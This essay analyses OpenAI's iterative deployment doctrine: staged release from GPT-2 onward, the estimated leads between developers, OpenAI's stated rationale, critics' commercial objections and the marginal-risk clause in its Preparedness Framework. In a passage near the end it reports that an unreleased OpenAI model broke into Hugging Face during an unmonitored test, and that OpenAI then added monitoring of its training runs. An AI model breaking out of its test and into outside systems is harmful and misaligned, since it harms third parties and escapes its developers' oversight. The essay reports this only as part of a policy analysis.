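# OpenAI's Iterative Deployment Doctrine and Whether It Would Survive Without Rivals

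## What iterative deployment is and what it would mean to have no rivals

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing increasingly capable AI models to the public and using what it learns from each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI considers the policy a safety measure, arguing that public use reveals problems early and gives society time to adapt. Critics reply that a company under commercial pressure would release its models anyway, and that the policy only provides a justification for doing so.

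While several developers compete closely, both accounts predict much the same behavior, so another OpenAI release does little to decide between them. Their predictions would differ if one developer were years ahead of every other, a position nobody is clearly in today. The question is whether that developer would still release each new model to the public as it was built, or keep the best ones for its own use.

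### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Iterative deployment grew out of OpenAI's decision to hold a model back. In February 2019, the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It withheld the full model over concerns about malicious use and released a much smaller one. This began a staged release, in which a developer releases one system in steps (by size, feature or group of users) and takes time between steps to look for harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the company's account of the process. GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion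 version in November.

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers monitored public forums for signs of misuse. They found people talking about misusing the model but saw nobody doing it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little of the technology. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that this kind of monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. Four research partners (Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin) studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Meanwhile, students elsewhere replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version.

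In its November post, OpenAI acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, and explained that it had kept to its own timetable so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from. This is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves when others move first, because the company was giving GPT-2 away and had no customers to lose by waiting. People still dispute what the episode showed. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history.

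OpenAI changed the form of release with its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in 2020 as a paid online service. Customers' software sent text to OpenAI's servers through an interface (an API) and got the model's output back. OpenAI kept the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model independently. In November 2022 it opened ChatGPT to everyone through a web page. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed such arrangements between full closure and full openness, and explained that they let a developer track how people use the model, limit the rate of requests and revoke access. A developer can't reliably do any of this once people have downloaded the model. Learning from use, the half of the doctrine that concerns the next model, depends heavily on that kind of control.

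By the spring of 2023, OpenAI was calling this policy iterative deployment. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes releasing new systems "to a steadily broadening group of people" and improving them with what the company learned. OpenAI had held GPT-4 for more than six months after training it, so the policy allowed for a delay between training and release.

### Staged release, limited access and internal deployment

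Iterative deployment applies to a series of models, while staged release applies to a single model. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 ended in November 2019, but iterative deployment has no final step. A developer can follow it while releasing each new model to everyone at once.

Limited access means making a model available only to chosen outside users, such as vetted security firms. Google DeepMind used it as the first step of a wider release of Gemini 4 Argon, giving partners the model on September 30, 2026, and the public access thirteen days later, on October 13 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A developer can also limit access without ever releasing the model to the public, and OpenAI has kept that option open. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, its 2025 statement of the doctrine, the company said it might one day restrict a risky model to trusted users, or even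 release tools or technologies that the model had developed "rather than the AI itself".

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Earlier definitions covered only models that were reserved for the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops that condition because it left out models that do safety-critical work in-house while also being on sale. The paper's own definition is narrower in another way, since it counts only work that shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. Dropping the condition makes sense for a product like OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which customers use but which the company's researchers also used to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

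An unreleased model is one that only, or almost only, its developer can use. A model in internal deployment may also be public, so internal deployment alone doesn't make a model unreleased. Mythos, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was unreleased for a time. Charnock and colleagues cited Anthropic's statement that staff used it widely in the later stages of its development, before release. A developer can also keep a model secret. The far end of Solaiman's scale is a fully trained system that only a select group inside the company knows exists.

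OpenAI now divides a model's development and release into three stages with separate precautions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containment during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. Whether the doctrine would survive without rivals depends on whether OpenAI would still give outsiders access to models it had deployed internally.

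OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework already links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards that the company must have in place before release or further development. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its model Astra as the first to reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. A model at this threshold can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was in preparation.

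### How far ahead anyone is

A developer has a secure lead when no rival could match its best model within the period it is planning for. A ten-week lead might be enough to win a season's customers, but it would be no use to a company that wanted to operate for two years as if it had no competition.

People who track AI usually express leads in months. They take the trailing model's score on a broad test, find the first day on which a leading public model had scored at least as high, and count the months from that day to the date of the comparison.

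Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made this calculation for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures rise by a day every day until the trailing developer releases something better, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Measured at release, the gap has varied without clearly closing. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

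Other measures give roughly similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the average gap on general capability at four months in the first part of 2026. The gap is wider on cybersecurity. In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, about as capable as the leading closed models had been in the spring. He gives a range because GLM-5.3's score of 160 falls between those of OpenAI's March model (157) and April model (162). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, raised this as a general problem with such estimates. Developers release models in jumps, so anyone measuring a gap has to round up, round down or fit a smooth curve, and scaling01 prefers the curve.

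The gaps between the leading closed developers, whose weights stay private, are smaller. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top at 169, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Raschka's day counts put the release of Fable 5.1 at September 1, so Google took six weeks to match it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models equated eight points with about four months. At that rate, Anthropic's five-point lead over Astra, though notable, came to two or three months.

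Even the order of the leaders depends on the test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in math and behind it in software engineering. In October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quoted a different Artificial Analysis index. Kimi scored 55 on that index, behind only Opus 5.5, while Astra, Argon and Fable 5.1 each scored 53.

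On this evidence, nobody clearly holds a secure lead unless the planning period is very short. But the figures above compare only models that outsiders can test, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a leader stopped releasing its best work, its measured lead would shrink as rivals caught up with its last public model, even if its real lead grew. The comparison is therefore reliable only while developers keep releasing their best models, a practice that may not continue without rivals.

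### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who argue about the doctrine often confuse three questions: whether rivals appear in the argument for gradual release, whether rivals cause the present practice, and whether the practice would continue if they disappeared. Answering one settles less about the others than it seems to.

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment mostly doesn't mention rivals. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, from February 2023, the company defended gradual deployment by arguing that a gradual transition to very powerful AI is better than a sudden one. It mentioned other developers only in passing. It recalled the promise in its Charter, a published statement of its principles, to assist other organizations rather than race them in the late stages of AGI development, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment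 that might make it change course. By that account, OpenAI would have one less reason to hold back if it had nobody to race. The 2025 statement makes the case for release without mentioning competitors. If the argument is sound, it should be about as sound for a developer working alone.

That tells us little about why OpenAI releases models when it does. A company can sincerely believe an argument and still choose its release dates in response to a competitor's launch. Some of OpenAI's proposals suggest that competitors matter a lot. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from the fall of 2026, it wrote that pacing the frontier would take collective action among laboratories and government measures to change their incentives. A developer that felt free to choose its own speed would have less need for either. But the passage is about how fast the whole field moves, and a company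 could feel pressure to move quickly while having separate reasons for giving the public access to its models.

Nobody has observed whether iterative deployment would continue without rivals, and the reasons for today's launches don't settle the question. Even if competitive pressure (the customers, revenue or standing that a developer expects to lose if it waits while others release) explains every launch today, a developer without that pressure might keep releasing models for the income. If the safety argument explains every launch instead, a company years ahead of its competitors would still face temptations that had never tested its belief in that argument.

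Whether the practice would survive also depends on what counts as survival. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI described learning by deploying "less powerful versions of the technology". A lone leader could do that indefinitely, releasing a new public model every few months while its own staff used models two generations ahead. From outside, this would look like iterative deployment, but the public would be adapting to models the developer had already moved past. Judging whether the practice had survived would therefore require knowing the gap between the best model inside the company and the best one available to everyone else.

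## OpenAI's argument for releasing models gradually

OpenAI built up its case for iterative deployment over several documents, mainly *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) and *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). Together, they give four reasons to release models on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A laboratory can't foresee everything people will do with a model. Institutions adjust better to several small changes than to one large one. People should try AI and have a say in it while the stakes are low. The benefits should also reach people early.

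Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false, and they don't all support the same policy. The limits of laboratory testing are a reason to let outsiders use a model at all. The difficulty of adjusting is a reason to keep each step small, while the early benefits are, if anything, a reason to release models sooner.

### What a laboratory can't teach

"There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," OpenAI wrote in April 2023. It argued that a developer can't predict every good use or abuse of a model through testing, but will learn of many from real users. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse, respond, and apply what it learns to the next model. Since it will have to make these discoveries eventually, it's better to make them with a weak model than a strong one. OpenAI had made this last point in February 2023, when it wrote that it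 wanted to avoid situations with only one chance to get things right.

The company drew the premise from its experience with GPT-3. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, which reviews its first two years of selling access to language models, reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* argues more broadly that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, so a developer that didn't deploy its models would be planning without real-world evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still making this argument in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* report, he told a conference that facing reality was the only way the company knew to make the technology safe.

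OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was studying open model weights. Working with Microsoft, the company had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It couldn't have done this if the hackers had been running downloaded copies. This is a good argument for offering models as an online service instead of giving away the weights, but a weaker one for releasing them at all, since hackers can't misuse a model that only its developer can reach. At most, OpenAI can claim that release taught it how such groups work before it had a model that would have helped them much more. That claim supports gradual release only if there is evidence that public use teaches lessons private testing would miss.

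### Time to adjust and a say in the outcome

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it expected powerful AI to make the world change much faster, and that people should adjust to this gradually. It argued that a gradual transition would give people outside the company time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and pass regulation. This assumes that governments and employers respond more to systems they have seen than to forecasts, which seems right. It also assumes that responding to a weak system prepares them for a strong one, which is less obvious.

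Altman (2026) gave the most recent full restatement in *Our principles*, where he wrote that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". He presented this as part of a larger effort at resilience. For example, a very capable model might help someone create a new pathogen, and no AI company could protect the public from that on its own. Society would need time to build defenses that work against any pathogen.

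OpenAI also wanted people to work out collectively what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". In April 2023 it added that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how AI develops, and that firsthand experience had drawn more groups into the discussion. This argument also assumes that people's early choices will still count later. Laws written for chatbots may barely apply to software agents. Customers can complain about a product or stop paying for it without influencing what the company trains next. Altman conceded part of this in 2026, when he wrote that AI laboratories shouldn't be the only ones making the key decisions.

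The remaining reason, early benefits, has little to do with safety. OpenAI thought in 2023 that more use of AI would generally lead to good, and that wide access would bring more research, less concentrated power and new ideas from more people. Altman was blunter in October 2026, when he pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reported his view that the world should put up with some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reported that he would not accept catastrophic risks. For risks short of catastrophe, early benefits are a poor argument for releasing models gradually, because a developer who cared only about those benefits would release every model on the day it was ready,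 however large the step.

### An illustrative calculation

An illustrative calculation shows why smaller steps might help and when they wouldn't. Suppose AI capability will rise by four units, and the difficulty of adapting to any jump is the square of its size.

| How the four units arrive | Cost of adapting |
|---|---|
| One jump of 4 | 4² = 16 |
| Two jumps of 2, with full recovery in between | 2² + 2² = 8 |
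| Four jumps of 1, with full recovery in between | 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 4 |
| Four jumps of 1, with no recovery in between | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16 |

If people fully recover between steps, *n* equal steps cause a total harm of 16/*n*, so four steps cause three quarters less harm than one. Without recovery, splitting the jump into steps doesn't reduce the harm, because people who haven't adjusted to one step face it together with the next, and four quick steps amount to a single jump of 4.

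Four small steps are easier in total than one big one only if a jump twice as large is more than twice as hard to handle. If difficulty were proportional to the size of the jump, the totals would be equal. Steps can also be too small. Suppose each release adds a fixed difficulty of 1, because offices have to retrain staff and regulators have to revisit their rules. The total difficulty is then 8 for four steps and 10 for eight steps half the size.

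Recovery is the weak point, because it depends on how fast capability grows as well as on the size of each release. Suppose capability rises by one unit every three months, and society takes six months to absorb a unit. After a year, four units have arrived and society has absorbed two. Releasing twice as often in steps half the size would leave society just as far behind. Iterative deployment therefore gives society enough time only if development is slow enough.

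In 2023, OpenAI predicted that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably go fast in its final stages. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that the world would have to meet major challenges far faster than human institutions were designed to. On either account, releasing models in small steps would help less just as the stakes became highest. OpenAI's answer was that the organizations building AGI would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, which is sensible but amounts to admitting that gradual release isn't enough.

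### Why the argument needs continuous progress

Most of OpenAI's case depends on a premise it explained in March 2025, that the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is true, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the present one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The only way to prepare for such a moment would be to practice for it by treating current systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI gave this as the thinking behind its handling of GPT-2.

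OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test for people in the field. Those who expected AGI to arrive suddenly thought the release made it more dangerous, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. This is a fair description of the disagreement, and it means that OpenAI's critics can accept everything it learned from ChatGPT and still deny that those lessons will apply to the systems they worry about.

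The argument depends on continuity, which requires that capabilities rise in reasonably small steps and that one model's failures resemble the next's. Small steps in capability don't guarantee similar failures. Models could get steadily better at finding software flaws for years until one could chain those flaws into complete attacks without human help. Its test scores might show nothing unusual, but the developer would suddenly need different safeguards. The Critical threshold that Astra reached in September 2026 describes roughly this kind of change.

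The blogger thezvi disputed both parts of the premise in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that AI development had already gone through several discontinuities and would go through more. He also expected many current trends in how AI systems behave to reverse, suddenly or gradually, once the systems were capable enough. A gradual reversal is more awkward for OpenAI's argument, because a developer could see smooth progress and still carry the wrong lessons forward as a tendency that looks safe today slowly turned into its opposite.

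OpenAI partly accepts this. In the same document it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and said that it might be wrong about how progress would unfold. Altman was more confident a year later, when he described the company's old nervousness about GPT-2 as "a misplaced worry". But GPT-2 turning out to be harmless is weak evidence that progress is continuous, because people who expected a break could have expected it in a later model.

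If progress isn't continuous, the argument is much weaker. Deployment would still bring benefits and help a developer fix problems in the model in use, but it would do much less to prepare anyone for AGI. By OpenAI's own reasoning, the right policy would then be closer to the one it adopted for GPT-2 and later abandoned.

Even if a developer's models improve smoothly, the public will experience that progress as smooth only if the developer chooses to release them often. If it improved its models a little every month but released one only every three years, everyone else would face a large jump each time.

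### Building early to avoid a sudden jump

OpenAI has also argued that starting early makes progress more gradual. In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman distinguished how long it takes for AGI to arrive (the timeline) from how quickly much more powerful successors follow (the takeoff). He wrote that many at OpenAI thought a short timeline and a slow takeoff would be safest. One reason he gave was that shorter timelines would leave "less of a compute overhang", or less spare computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

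If everyone stopped AI research for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, developers could then put ten years' worth of extra computing power into methods they already understood, and capability would jump. If they had instead used the chips as they became available, capability would have risen more steadily, limited by the supply of new chips. Building early therefore keeps unused computing power from accumulating, but it also means reaching AGI sooner.

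*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this argument from outside OpenAI, though its authors didn't fully accept it. It adds the claim that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems and governments could respond to actual developments rather than predictions. Whether building early is worthwhile depends heavily on how much more. If it removes a year of preparation now and adds six months during takeoff, the trade breaks even only if a month then is worth two now.

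The reconstruction also explains Altman's other reason, that short timelines make coordination easier. When it was written, there were only a handful of frontier laboratories, all Western, and most took AI risk seriously. That part of the argument is weaker now that the best open-weight model is Chinese and only months behind the leaders.

One reader of the reconstruction replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* disagrees with Altman and argues that takeoff would probably be slower on longer timelines. Building AGI early would use up idle chips, as the overhang argument holds, but companies might still be able to spend many times more on chips than they were spending, which would give them plenty of room to scale it up quickly.

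The best-known objection was based on OpenAI's own conduct. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that Altman had warned of the dangers of surplus computing power only a year earlier. According to the article, he was unlikely to raise anything like that sum, but even one percent of it would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. A larger supply of chips would speed up AI progress without any matching gain in understanding.

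OpenAI could reply that a company running its chips at full capacity from the first day would have no idle stock to cause a jump. This answers the ten-year-pause scenario, but not a jump caused by better methods. If someone discovered a far more efficient way to train or run AI, the jump would be larger the more chips there were in the world that could switch to the new method, including chips already in use.

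OpenAI has since moved further in the direction Obsolete criticized. In *Our principles*, Altman defended "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as a way to make prosperity universal, and called for much cheaper AI infrastructure. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's Sarah Friar described a strategy that runs from data centers to consumer devices, and announced Jalapeño, the company's first in-house chip for running trained models. It's hard to find the worry about overhang in any of this. The damage to the doctrine is limited, though, because the footnote concerned when to build AGI, and the reasons for releasing models gradually don't depend on it.

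### The exceptions OpenAI wrote in

OpenAI never promised to release everything. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* says the company would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if risks such as help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, or an unsafe race came to outweigh the benefits.

In its 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI said that it wouldn't deploy a model with High or Critical risk, or even train a Critical one, unless safeguards could bring the risk down to Medium. It also suggested warning the operators of critical infrastructure about a dangerous new capability, or giving them the model early, before a wide release. It compared this to the way security researchers delay publishing a software flaw until defenders have patched it. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands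 of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The two options in the 2025 document, restricting a model to trusted users and releasing only what it makes, preserve different parts of the case for deployment. If a few hundred vetted security firms use a model, its developer still learns from outsiders, but the public does not adapt to the model or get a say in it. If a company instead keeps a model private and sells a drug the model designed, patients benefit early, but hardly anyone outside the company gains experience with the AI. A developer that relied on the second option for long would give up the doctrine's purposes other than delivering benefits.

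Altman widened the exceptions in 2026. He wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade some of its users' freedom for more resilience, and others when it would have to work with governments and competitors on serious safety problems before going further. The company has since used some of this latitude. For example, it scrapped the release of a model over safety concerns in September 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

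The exceptions are reasonable, and a doctrine without any would be reckless. But most of them let OpenAI judge when the risks outweigh the benefits, and none limits how long a model may stay private.

### Which premises depend on rivals

The main premises would still largely hold if OpenAI had a secure lead. Its testers would be no better at predicting abuse, and they might be worse, since companies now learn from one another's public failures and a lone leader would have only its own to study. Users would benefit from a good model just as much if it had no competition.

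The argument about adjustment would become stronger without rivals. Today, if OpenAI held back a model, the public would probably get a similar one from Anthropic or Google within months. A developer years ahead of everyone else would decide alone how large a step the public faced. In the earlier calculation, if it held back three models and released the fourth, the public would face one jump of 4 instead of four steps of 1, because no rival would release similar models in the meantime.

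OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said in November 2026 that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". A secure lead would remove that protection. Altman had written in April that power should be spread among people rather than held by a few companies that control superintelligence. If he meant it, a lone OpenAI would also have more reason than it has now to give people a say by sharing its models. Access to a model isn't the same as control over it, but people would have neither if OpenAI kept its best model private.

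Some supporting arguments do depend on rivals. In 2024 OpenAI told the NTIA that today's frontier capabilities "will eventually proliferate widely", which implies that withholding a model only delays their spread. If the developer had a secure lead, that delay would last as long as it had planned. The outside reconstruction of Altman's case also argues that if one company doesn't deploy a system, another will deploy something similar later and the public will face a larger jump. This argument loses its force when no other company is close. Much of the case for building early does too, because a lone leader worried about spare computing power could leave it unused, or use it slowly, without fearing that a competitor would use it first.

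When OpenAI does mention rivals, it mostly describes them as an obstacle to caution. In April 2023 it called for global governance so that no one would cut corners to get ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported OpenAI's argument that laboratories need shared rules because cautious ones would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI said that its pause in September 2026 had come "at a real competitive cost". Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, quoted Altman calling the race a bad thing and asking for more caution. These statements suggest that OpenAI would move more slowly without rivals, but they give no reason for it to stop releasing models to the public.

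As stated, the doctrine should therefore apply to a developer with a secure lead at least as much as to one in a close race. But the leading developer could still keep its best model private for years without breaking any promise, if it judged that the risks of release had come to outweigh the benefits. Outsiders who had never used the model would struggle to tell whether that judgment was honest.

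## The argument that the doctrine serves commercial ends

Critics who see the doctrine as a justification for what OpenAI would do anyway disagree about whether the company believes its own argument. Some think OpenAI's sincerity hardly matters.

### The search for a business model

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, traced OpenAI's finances in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. At a public event in the spring of 2019, Altman said that the company had never made any revenue and had "no current plans to make revenue". Its soft promise to investors was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the most obvious way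 to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. By 2024 it had built products and was projecting annualized revenue of $3.4 billion.

OpenAI therefore needed money from its models years before it published its full case for gradual release in 2023. Merchant adds that talk of dangerous AI also helped the company attract press, investors and recruits. He calls it "immaterial" whether the people involved believe in the risks, since the talk works as marketing either way.

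This history gives OpenAI a commercial reason to release models, but it doesn't rule out another reason. Some of Merchant's own evidence also fits badly with a commercial scheme. He finds that ChatGPT's success surprised the company and wasn't part of a careful product plan. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, saying it wanted to learn from users about the system's strengths and weaknesses.

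A further problem with the marketing explanation is that critics have applied it to opposite decisions. Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that some people had called the withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that OpenAI's 2025 defense of releasing models felt like "marketing". If withholding a model and releasing one both count as marketing, neither decision can test the explanation.

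### What a sincere gradualist would do

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 article in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi examined two remarks in which Altman praised "gradual iterative deployment" at a developer conference. Mizrahi called the phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure", arguing that releasing a faulty product repeatedly doesn't fix its faults. He imagined a drug company urging people to take a drug with known safety problems so they could get a feel for the world to come as its drugs improved. Real drug companies have to test their products on consenting volunteers and make a case for safety before selling them.

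Mizrahi is right that the two remarks don't explain how release makes anything safer, though OpenAI's longer written statements do. His analogy also helps OpenAI a little. As he notes, researchers keep running trials after a drug is approved, to study it in a larger population and over a longer time. So drug researchers also learn from public use, but only after the company has convinced someone outside it that the drug is safe enough to sell.

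In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander objected to the speed of OpenAI's releases. He argued that a company that really wanted society to adapt gradually would release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned everything they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of them. Alexander concluded that OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it wasn't doing lots of research in secret and then releasing everything at once.

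Alexander compared OpenAI's plan to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, but says nothing about pumping less oil in the meantime. An environmentalist might be grateful at first, then wonder who decides when the threat has begun. Alexander conceded that every bit of warming does harm, while an early chatbot may do none. But he thought even harmless chatbots brought dangerous systems closer. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, safety researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

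He then built a better defense of OpenAI's speed than the company had published. If a careful developer is two years ahead of a careless one, it can use that lead to slow down only once. The extra two years would help researchers more just before dangerous systems arrive than they would now, so the developer should go fast now and slow down later. A related defense is that fast progress might cause an early, limited disaster that would alarm governments while they still had years to respond.

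Alexander doubted both. Rivals had caught up with OpenAI's language models within months, so the company had no lead to save. The plan also relies on a developer using its lead well when the time comes, "instead of capitalizing on it to release lucrative products". A developer with a secure lead would already have reached that point.

His own standard is too strict. Society may never fully adapt to anything, and a developer that waited for it would never release a second model. If it waited alone, rivals that didn't wait would set the pace. But OpenAI's 2023 plan didn't specify any amount of adaptation that had to happen before the next release, so it's hard to say what pace would have been too fast.

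OpenAI has since stopped some of its work, which the imaginary oil company never does. In August 2026, Constantin reported, it paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20 percent more computing power. These steps came after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI wasn't monitoring because it had underestimated the model. So OpenAI did accept delays and use more computing power to respond to a threat, but only after the threat had materialized, as Alexander's environmentalist would have feared.

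### Brundage and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage's criticism carries more weight than most because he took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. He praised most of OpenAI's March 2025 statement of the doctrine but said the company was rewriting history by presenting its caution over GPT-2 as suited to a sudden arrival of AGI. He said none of that caution had depended on expecting sudden AGI. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

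His larger worry was that if OpenAI's staff come to remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, anyone who wants to delay the release of a later model will need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and without it the company will "just keep shipping". Nolan also quoted Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who had the impression that OpenAI was preparing justifications for departing from its past safety standards.

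The release history supports Brundage's account of how the model was released. OpenAI put out larger and larger versions over nine months, with monitoring in between, which is about as iterative as the release of a single model can be. The motives are harder to establish, because people at the same company can back a decision for different reasons. OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment.

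The document Brundage criticized partly addresses the burden of proof. OpenAI wrote there that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", though this doesn't settle who has to prove what. The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published a month later, puts the burden on the people who want to release the most dangerous models. A model that reaches the High threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it.

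That burden may not be heavy, since the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear how much assurance would count as sufficient. The rule also leaves out harms, such as damage to education or to trust in what people read, that are too small or too slow to meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Brundage's worry is still reasonable for those harms.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

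The best documentary evidence that rivals affect OpenAI's release decisions is the section on marginal risk in the same framework. OpenAI wrote there that it could adjust the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if it could "rigorously confirm" that another developer had developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is looser than the text. The clause lets OpenAI change its safeguards and doesn't itself permit any release. It also covers High models, and OpenAI could invoke it when a rival had only developed a model. OpenAI attached three conditions:

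- It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back this up.

The reasoning is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI normally requires an 8, and a careless rival releases a comparable model at 3. If attackers move to the rival's model, OpenAI's extra protection prevents few attacks, so OpenAI could drop to 4 and still meet every condition. A second careful developer with the same rule could do the same. Neither would fall below the rival's 3, so the rule prevents a race to zero, but it still lets the least careful developer's choices weaken everyone else's safeguards. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival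 later improves.

Under another passage that press coverage mostly overlooked, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment, so rivals can influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing anything.

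None of this proves that the doctrine is a pretext, since a company that cared only about profit would want such a clause, but one that cared only about total harm in the world might too. The clause does show that OpenAI expects careless competitors to lower the level of safeguards that OpenAI can usefully maintain. A developer with no close rival couldn't use the clause and would have to meet its own full standard. On this evidence, the absence of rivals would make release slower and more careful but wouldn't end it.

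The clause may not last. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, then announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

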